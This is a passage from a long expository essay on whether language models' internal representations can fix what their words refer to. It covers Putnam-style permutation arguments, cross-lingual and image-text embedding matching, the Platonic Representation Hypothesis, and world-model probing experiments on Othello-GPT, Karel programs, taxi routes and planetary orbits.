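The mathematician Max Newman raised the disputed part of the argument in a 1928 paper about physics. Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that this would leave people knowing almost nothing.

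If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, the structure consists of three ordered pairs: Anna and Ben, Ben and Carla, Anna and Carla. Any three spoons have the same structure if we assign one to each person and define a relation that holds between two spoons whenever the first one's person is taller than the second one's. We can always do this because, in logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. So, as Russell conceded, to say that some relation or other gives a collection this structure is to say only that the collection has enough members.

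The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction to argue against the idea that true sentences can fix what words refer to. As *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) explains, the construction starts with an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true, then permutes the things the words refer to. *Einleitung* (2025), a German introduction to Putnam's essays, traces this version to his *Models and Reality* (1980) and notes that scholars disagree about whether its mathematical apparatus is essential.

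Suppose a key is in a drawer and a cabinet stands beside them. Now let "the key" refer to the drawer, "the drawer" to the cabinet and "the cabinet" to the key, and let "is in" hold only between the drawer and the cabinet, in that order. "The key is in the drawer" is now about the drawer and the cabinet, and it is still true. "The cabinet is in the drawer" is still false. If every other expression can be reinterpreted in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so even a complete list of true sentences would not single out the ordinary interpretation.

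The natural reply is that some interpretations are better than others. "Key" should refer to keys because keys, not drawers, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", because someone can also reinterpret the word "cause". His critics respond that the causal connection itself determines what "key" refers to, whether or not anybody has a theory about it.

Putnam's argument covers every sentence that anyone accepts, so it casts as much doubt on what human words refer to as on what a model's tokens refer to. To use it against language models alone, a sceptic has to add that people have something models lack, and that this fixes what their words refer to. Causal contact with things is the obvious candidate, but then the objection to the model is that it lacks this contact, and the ambiguity of patterns only explains why contact is needed.

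Both constructions also depend on a free choice of relations. If the relation among the spoons has to be "longer than", as measured with a ruler, little freedom remains. Three spoons of equal length won't fit at all, and three of different lengths fit in only one way. Once the relations on both sides are fixed, whether a pattern can be matched to one set of things depends on how irregular the pattern is, which researchers can test.

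### A model whose tokens change with every text

A model with shuffled IDs can still learn about each token throughout training. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Lexinvariant Language Models* by giving every token a new random vector for each training text. The vector stays the same within a text, and the model uses it both to read the token and to score it as a possible next token. The model can learn how English works in general, but it cannot store anything about a particular token from one text to the next.

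A lexinvariant model gives the same probability to any two texts that differ only by a one-for-one swap of symbols. If the tokens are letters, it must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability.

They illustrate how such a model can still predict, using the example of a language with only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", which are equally common. Suppose the model has received "aba". The next letter is b if this is the start of the second text, but a if it is the start of the first text with the letters swapped. The model can only give each letter a probability of one half. If b arrives, only the second text fits, and the model can predict the rest with certainty.

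Huang and colleagues proved that this works for any language. They compared the true next-token probabilities with those of an ideal lexinvariant model, which averages over all possible swaps. With high probability, the average difference falls below ε once the text reaches a length of about

d / ε⁴

where d is the size of the vocabulary and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes sixteen times as much text. The idea behind the proof is that each new token either reveals something about the swap or is about equally likely under all the swaps that remain plausible. In the second case, the model doesn't know which swap is right but loses almost nothing by its ignorance.

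In practice, a model with 150 million weights and single characters as tokens came fairly close to an ordinary one. After 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38 (about 1.76 bits per character), compared with 2.00 (1 bit) for the ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because few of the tokens in a short text occur more than once.

The researchers also tested whether the model had worked out the swap. They trained a probe to predict the real letter behind each symbol from the model's internal activity. Over the last hundred characters of a text, its predictions were correct 99.6% of the time on average. In one example, they replaced every b with z. When Joe carried a "zat", the probe's most likely letters for z were b, c, h and m. After the wind blew the zat "zackward", it predicted b.

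The researchers supplied these letter names by training the probe on the right answers. The model itself recognised that a symbol in this text plays the part that b plays in English. It could do this because it had learned the pattern of English from other texts, so it was matching one pattern of text to another.

### Matching two languages or two models

Matching also works between patterns from separate sources. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Conneau, Lample and colleagues took word vectors from models trained separately on each language and, without a dictionary or translated sentences, looked for a rotation that would lay one language's vectors over the other's. They trained a discriminator network to distinguish rotated English vectors from real Spanish ones, and adjusted the rotation until the network could not. Words that were then each other's nearest neighbours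 served as a provisional dictionary for improving the rotation. The first translation was right for about 82% of test words from English to Spanish, but only about a third from English to Chinese. Yin, Mao and colleagues note in *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) that such searches can fail even when a suitable mapping exists.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that turn a whole passage into one vector. They collected a million vectors from each of two such models, using different passages for each. Their system, vec2vec, translates vectors between the models through a shared intermediate space. They trained it to produce vectors that a discriminator cannot tell from genuine ones, to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to keep similar vectors similar after translation.

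To test vec2vec, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the other model's vector for the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it was for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair, compared with 0% without translation. For models built on the same base network, vec2vec did just as well, but untranslated vectors already scored at least 99%, so those results are not evidence that the method works.

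On medical records, which differ from the questions and encyclopedia text used in training, accuracy fell to 1% for two pairs of models. Translations into the vectors of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, were right at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable. In one comparison of two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. When Jha and colleagues used only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy dropped to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%.

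Still, the successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a pattern of vectors fits anything equally well. They also mean that someone who steals a database of vectors can learn about the documents behind it. In a test on 50 company emails, GPT-4o judged that text reconstructed from translated vectors revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. But the thief still needs a key, in the form of a second model that turns known text into vectors.

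### Matching pictures to words

Images are a harder case, and closer to what the sceptic has in mind. An example with three words and invented distances shows the method. In a text model, "cat" and "dog" are 2 apart, "dog" and "airplane" 8, and "cat" and "airplane" 9. In an image model, three groups of unlabelled photographs, A, B and C, are separated by 2.1 (A to C), 8.2 (A to B) and 9.1 (B to C). There are six ways to assign the words to the groups. If A is "dog", B is "airplane" and C is "cat", the three differences between the text and image distances add up to 0.4. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" gives 2.0, and the other four assignments all give more than 12. But if "cat" and "dog" had been equally far from "airplane" in the text model, the text distances would not have favoured either of the two best assignments.

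Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, did this between image models and text models for ten categories, which have about 3.6 million possible assignments. With DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, the assignment with the lowest mismatch was right for up to 80% of categories on one collection of photographs and 100% on another. Guessing would give 10%. Standard search methods often found assignments with only slightly more mismatch, and these were hardly better than random.

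The researchers had used labels to sort the photographs into categories before averaging their vectors. When an algorithm grouped the photographs instead, the matching still labeled up to 51.1% of individual photographs correctly. They also matched larger sets, of up to about 40 categories, but only after choosing categories that the two models arranged in similar ways. That choice required knowing the right answers in advance, so those results show that some good matches exist, but not that someone without those answers could find them in an arbitrary set.

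More recent methods match individual photographs with individual captions. They are usually scored by the proportion of captions they rank above an image's true caption, which is 0.5 for guessing. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) sort the images and the captions into 30 clusters each, then pair image clusters with caption clusters so that the distances between clusters agree as well as possible. They repeat this 30 times to get a rough starting point. Their program then alternates between pairing captions with images and finding the best rotation for the current pairs.

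Yin and colleagues found that this procedure often fails for a single image model and a single text model. Its error exceeded 0.05 in 68 of 105 runs. When they pooled seven image models and three text models, none of the 105 results exceeded that threshold. All the image models had processed the same photographs, so the researchers could combine their vectors photograph by photograph, and they did the same for the texts. Only the connection between photographs and texts remained unknown.

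| Method | Average error | Wrong captions ranked above the right one, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| One image model and one text model, no pairs | 0.154 | 1,540 |
| Pooled models, no pairs | 0.0099 | 99 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 0.0006 | 6 |

The second row comes from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which also supplies the figure for CLIP. Yin and colleagues got a similar result, 0.1457, when they ran the same procedure on their own selection of models.

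By contrast, *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that three methods without pairs performed almost at chance on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, and concludes that at least a few known pairs are necessary in its setting. The rough starting point may explain some of the difference, since Schnaus and colleagues found that random starts help little. The choice of models evidently matters too.

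The successful experiments used photographs and captions from two halves of one dataset, so both sides covered the same kinds of scene in similar proportions. This made matching easier, but such similarity is not guaranteed in general. Schnaus and colleagues also got a coarse match with captions from a different dataset, but those captions described photographs too. Text in general includes subjects such as tax law and theology, which have no obvious counterpart in pictures.

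### Whether different models converge

These methods work only if separately trained models arrange their representations in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality that produced their data, whether they are trained on text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know objects only from their shadows on a wall.

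The main evidence comes from a test on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each pair, the researchers found the ten nearest images in an image model and the ten nearest captions in a text model, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. Stronger language models overlapped more with the image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this test detects only coarse agreement. In a small collection, the closest match for a picture of a car may be any other car. In a larger one, an image model finds a car in the same pose, while a text model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower figure is still far above chance, but two models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Among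 newer language models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer brought closer agreement with images. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not fully explain the gap.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise just because a model has longer vectors or more layers to choose from. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures of overall arrangement, but stronger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure, so this remaining agreement is not fine-grained either.

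Other critics question the cause of the similarity. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tjandrasuwita and others in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on one common measure, so a high score can come from a shared network design without any learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models are converging on.

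The matching experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because a false similarity would not put the right caption near the top of the ranking. They suggest that the agreement is real but mostly coarse. On average, even the pooled models ranked about 400 of roughly 40,000 captions above the right one. That is accurate enough to tell a kitchen from a ski slope, but not to pick out one kitchen among hundreds.

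*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. Better scores would not remove this objection. Two models could agree perfectly because of some regularity in how people take and describe photographs, and that agreement alone would not determine whether their vectors represented cats or typical photographs of cats.

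### Who has the second side

The matching results count against a strong reading of the claim that the same sequences could encode English or something else entirely. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, a transformer's vectors could have come from the brain activity of a fish, but there is no reason to expect that activity to have the detailed structure of English text. An observer with data on both fish brains and English text could probably rule the fish out. However, Yin and colleagues warn that a matching score can be high even when the matches are wrong, and they propose checking whether other pairs of models support the same matches.

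But the observer needs both sets of data to find the match. Researchers had the photographs as well as the text, and the image vectors were connected to cats because cameras had been pointed at cats. The researchers learn from the match which word vector goes with which photographs, but nothing changes in the text model, which has no photographs to compare. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare words to entries in a shared codebook. They argue that text contains the index and the relations between its entries, while the content comes from the senses of whoever reads it.

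A good match doesn't establish reference, either. A photograph of one identical twin matches the other just as well, but it is a photograph only of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Someone who accepts a causal account of reference can still use the match to support the case that a model's words refer. Text matches photographs because people saw cats and wrote about them, so the match is evidence that the text has the right kind of history. However, a matching score can't show whether a model can inherit reference through that history.

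The experiments do show that a learner might need very little contact with the world. Michael's octopus, who had worked out the relations between colour words, needed only a few examples on land to connect the words with what he saw. A text-trained system that later acquired a camera would also have both words and sights, and the pattern it had learned from text would make them much easier to connect. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary, never gets anything outside the dictionary to connect the words to.

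### Left and right

A symmetrical pattern can be matched in more than one way, even when the relations on both sides are fixed. A symmetry is a rearrangement that leaves every relation as it was, such as exchanging "cat" and "dog" when both are equally far from "airplane". The best-known example is exchanging left and right. *It's a (Blind) Match!* lists symmetry as one reason a matching can have several equally good answers.

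Suppose someone describes a left-hand glove by giving the distance between every two points on it. A right-hand glove of the same pattern has the same distances. Mirroring the glove changes the sign of every point's x-coordinate, but the distance between two points depends on x only through (x₁ − x₂)², which stays the same.

Text contains more than distances. It also includes statements that most people write with their right hand, that the heart is slightly to the left, and that someone facing north has east on the right. A learner can tell the words "left" and "right" apart because people use them differently. But in a complete mirror image of this world, most people would write with what we call the left hand, and they would call it the right. Their books could be the same as ours, word for word, so a reader who had only the books could not tell which of the two worlds they described.

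A physics experiment could teach a distant reader which side we call left. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that the electrons from spinning cobalt nuclei tend to leave in the direction opposite to the nuclei's spin, as the usual right-hand rule defines it. In a mirror, they leave in the same direction as the spin. Until the 1950s, physicists had assumed that the laws of nature treated mirror images alike. We could send the reader instructions for the experiment, but the reader would have to live under the same laws and carry it out, so even this method depends on doing something in the world.

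The choice between left and right leaves much less open than Newman's argument suggested, since he concluded that pure structure fixes only the number of things. A reader might know how "left" relates to hands, hearts, compass points and road signs, and need only to learn which of two directions it means. Seeing a crowd of people writing would settle every use of both words, because most people write with their right hand. If someone had secretly mirrored all the photographs used in a matching experiment, the method could still find a consistent match, but with every left and right swapped.

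Some philosophers would deny that anything is missing. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011) describes a structuralist view on which swapping the objects underlying a pattern only produces a second description of the same state of affairs. By similar reasoning, the two mirror worlds would be a single world described twice, and the books would leave nothing out. This is plausible if the reader is mirrored along with everything else. It helps less with a robot that has learned only from text and is told to turn left at the church, because the robot is already in the road and has to turn one way or the other.

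## A model trained only on lists of Othello moves

Researchers can't easily use ordinary text to test whether prediction builds an internal map of the world, such as one that tracks where a character's keys are, because nobody can list everything the text is about. A board game is easier to use because its whole world at any moment is the position on the board, which a short program can work out from the moves. Researchers can therefore train a model only on moves and check whether its internal activity encodes the position.

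The best-known experiment uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and those discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to determine its current colour.

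### Twenty million games and no board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. A game is a list of up to 60 tokens, and every token starts training with a random embedding. Neither the move lists nor the initial embeddings specify that C4 is next to B4, that the squares form a grid, or that there are two players with discs of different colours.

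The researchers trained one model on 20 million games generated by choosing legal moves at random, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On games held back from training, the first model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The figure was 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network, so a guess is rarely legal by luck.

To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. They tested it on games it could not have seen, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. But a model might use shortcuts to produce legal moves without representing the board, so the researchers examined the model's internals.

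### Reading the board with a probe

The researchers trained probes to take the model's activity after a given move and classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong at best. The same kind of probe got at least 25.4% wrong on an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, got at least 20.4% wrong on the trained model, not far below the 26.7% or more on the untrained one.

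Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in some complicated, nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

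Suppose a white disc is on D3. When White is about to move, the model's activity for that square lies in the "mine" direction. After White moves, it lies in the "yours" direction because it is Black's turn. A linear probe has fixed weights, so weights that detect white on one turn will detect black on the next. Such a probe can learn which squares are empty but not the colours of the others. It would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on about half of the rest, or roughly 76% overall. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for black and white levelled off at 75%. The nonlinear probe did better because it could combine whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it was.

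The relative code also suits the task because both players follow the same rules, so a model that records "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, though they were stronger in deeper models.

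### What an intervention adds

A probe alone is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the moves determine the board, so a powerful probe trained on the right answers might learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from a plain record of the moves. Van Duijn and colleagues raise this worry about Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. The comparison with an untrained network partly addresses it, and the linear probes address it better, because a weighted sum is too simple to compute all the flips in a game.

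The other reason is that a model may contain information without using it. A probe could read the board perfectly from activity that has no effect on the predicted move. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity to see whether its output changes as expected.

Li and colleagues took a partly played game and chose one square to change, for example by turning a white disc black. They adjusted the model's activity at the last move in small steps until the probe read the new colour. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because otherwise the model partly restored the original board from information they had not changed. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted every legal move left out and every illegal move included.

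The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edit can't have worked on these boards merely by making the model's activity resemble its activity for some other legal list of moves, because no such list leads to them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activity. Flipping a disc this way cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this kind of research to a case in which someone hears calls that nearly always name a legal Othello move, then finds a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the current position.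 Probing the model is like finding the seeds, and intervening is like moving one and listening for a different call.

Many researchers call such a structure a world model, meaning an internal structure that mirrors relations in some domain and is used by the system to produce its output. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites work on chess that used both probes and edits and reached similar conclusions.

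The board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so the model may not need the whole position. Yet editing the board still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model finds legal moves in more than one way, or that it makes a quick estimate in early layers and corrects it later with the board.

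### Programs for a robot on a grid

Intermediate states also matter in programming and are directly relevant to Bender and Koller's Java example. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. The paper's version of Karel has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker.

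Each training text contained five pairs of grids, written out square by square, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to predict the next token in 500,000 such texts, which didn't include the grids produced between commands. It then wrote programs for 10,000 new sets of five grid pairs, and 92.4% of the programs worked for all five pairs in their set.

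Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict, from the model's activity after each command, which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting point and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3 out of 100 on a combined measure. During the second half of training, the scores rose closely in step with the proportion of programs that worked.

The training text paired each program with its inputs and outputs, so the model's activity might have contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. The probe could then have learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the model's activity the same but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five commands got new meanings. For example, "move" now turned the robot left. They ran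 the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to report where the robot would have been. If the model had stored only a list of commands, a probe should have been able to learn any of these meanings about equally well.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
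| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so the activity must contain something specific to what the commands really do. It also fits this explanation that exchanging left and right reduced accuracy the least, because that change mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's real path, which a probe can easily derive from the original. However, the most powerful probe still scored 76.1 when all five meanings had changed, which suggests that such a probe can work out much of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings and not the model's activity, so their control does not establish that the model uses the robot's position when it writes the next command, a point on which the Othello evidence is stronger.

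Jin and Rinard's grid pairs work much like the unit tests in Bender and Koller's argument. The Karel model learned to use the pairs through next-token prediction alone, as Michael had argued a model could. The experiment does not test whether a model can learn what words like "coconut" mean.

### One board, many small rules

Finding a board inside Othello-GPT doesn't explain how the model computes it. A person would update the position after every move, but Othello-GPT can't do that for a whole game, because it would need up to 60 updates in a row and has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is available only in a late layer, by which point the current board should also be nearly complete.

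*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that the model instead combines many local rules that are usually right. For example, when someone has played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the model's activity towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

Individual units in the network, called neurons, also detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found 610 neurons that responded to small groups of them with very high accuracy. In three middle layers alone, these neurons covered about three quarters of the arrangements. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game. When the researchers switched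 off arrangement-detecting neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Switching them off in the final layer raised it by 15 points, so those neurons seem to reduce probabilities that earlier layers have set too high.

The report's best guess was that the model has only these independent rules, though it could not rule out that the model also has a single compact procedure. Readers replied in the comments that the internals of any fast parallel computation look like a set of independent rules. Even a simple program that checks each square in turn would become many separate local checks if a machine ran them all at once.

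The local rules help compute the model's representation of the board, so explaining its moves by those rules is compatible with explaining them by the board. But these local rules are evidence against the idea that the model derives the board from an understanding of the rules of Othello. Unlike a compact procedure that is right in every position, a collection of approximate rules may fail in rare ones, which could explain why 0.01% of the model's moves are illegal.

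### Taxi routes and a map that looked wrong

Checking whether a model's moves are legal is sometimes a very weak test of whether it tracks the board. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns. If each column could hold 1,000 discs, a model that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would choose a legal one more than 99% of the time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for tests that extend beyond the next token.

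Their main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated routes between these points on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

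Nearly every turn the models rated most likely was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. The researchers then used a harder test to check whether the models could identify when two different routes led to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, the same continuations should be possible after both routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

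The researchers also drew a street map from the random-walk model's routes. Their program used real streets where it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map still contained many impossible streets, some labelled north-west but running east, others passing over the streets between their ends. Scattered mistakes could not easily explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the models were far from recovering the map of New York.

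Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model. They could read the current intersection from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they picked two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activity and added the second's. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the move that led from the second intersection to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so in only 8% of tests when they used the vectors of random intersections.

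According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes errors because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their vectors overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the vector for another intersection can dominate, and the model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's true position. This happens mostly on long routes when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training. In the map-drawing test, the start and end were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training.

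Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of routes with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with severe detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the routes with severe detours still failed, so losing track of its location may not be the model's only problem. But the experiment shows why the drawing was misleading, since a driver with a perfect map will also describe impossible routes if he is wrong about where he is.

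The reply does not work for the other two models. The last column of the table below comes from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other columns come from Vafa and colleagues. The detours replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Score for recognising the same place | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy |
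|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The three models perform the same without detours, but with detours the models with poor internal maps almost always fail, while the one with a good map is unaffected. The amount of training text may partly explain this, but the model in the middle row was trained on more than ten times as many routes as the one above it and did no better. A more likely cause is that a shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a model can predict such routes well without learning where a wrong turn would lead.

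The Othello models differ in a similar way. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, the model trained on random games did well and kept playing legally after detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as a detour took it away from expert play. Again the amount of data differed, with far more random games than championship ones.

### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

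Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained their motion by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' changing positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

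The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They reasoned that it should need only a few examples if it had already learned Newton's law. To see what it had learned, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers replaced the transformer with a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

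The researchers tested Othello models in a related way. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small number of labelled games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that produce the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better at this than one that wasn't (0.70 against 0.71). It was also more likely to give the same label to two different boards, especially when they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves.

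Prediction rewards a model for keeping whatever affects the next token, so it makes sense that boards with the same legal moves end up with similar vectors. The model may still retain the differences between them. In the random-walk taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns also have similar vectors, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell them apart. They argue that this grouping helps, because a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn.

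### Whether the orbit test was fair

Two replies in February 2026 criticized different parts of the orbit study. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the way the coordinates were tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model began with no information about which intervals were close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings only roughly (R² of about 0.86). A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in these embeddings, and a model must be able to measure distance to apply a law that depends on it.

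Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They found that what the model learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. A transformer with access to a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler did. A transformer limited to the most recent positions developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Both methods can predict the same orbit, so the data alone did not determine which one the model learned.

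Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected to the fine-tuning because it changes the model's weights and so may destroy what the researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment using a linear probe on the unaltered network. The probe's readings had a correlation above 0.90 with Newton's inverse-square law, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also hide a failure to learn. In a simulation of an exploding star, the fine-tuned model gave accurate answers even though the original model had not learned the physics.

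The high correlation is weaker evidence that the model uses Newton's law than it may seem. A planet's acceleration is roughly its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. A model that has these three positions therefore also has the acceleration, by addition and subtraction. That acceleration will follow the inverse-square law whether the model calculated a force or continued an ellipse. To tell which it did, researchers would need to intervene as they did with Othello, by changing the force recorded in the model and checking whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

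### What a board made of moves contains

Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model show that a model trained on sequences can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. Both have an internal state that corresponds to a situation their training data never displayed, and changing that state changes their predictions in the right way. The shortest-route models show equally clearly that good predictions don't guarantee such a state. A model with a low loss may have learned an accurate map, a patchy, unreliable one, or the elliptical shape of an orbit without the force that produces it, so researchers have to examine each model separately.

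It is harder to say what Othello-GPT's board represents. If someone had named the squares from a mirror image of the board, the lists of moves and the trained model could have been exactly the same. This hardly matters for Othello, because the game consists of how its moves and positions are related, and the model has learned nearly all of that. People could play it with bottle caps or on paper. But keys and cabinets also have a colour, a weight and a place in a room, and it is not obvious how much of this a model could learn from sequences of words.

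## What text alone teaches about colour, place and the senses

Othello consists almost entirely of relations between moves and positions, but a word like "red" seems to involve more. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. Some say it is a colour, and others mention wavelengths of light or cells in the eye, but a child who knows none of this can pick out red things.

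A person can know how red relates to other colours (it is closer to orange than to green), which things are red (ripe strawberries, for example), and what red looks like. Sighted people usually learn all three together, but someone born blind can know the first two without ever having seen a colour.

### How close red is to orange

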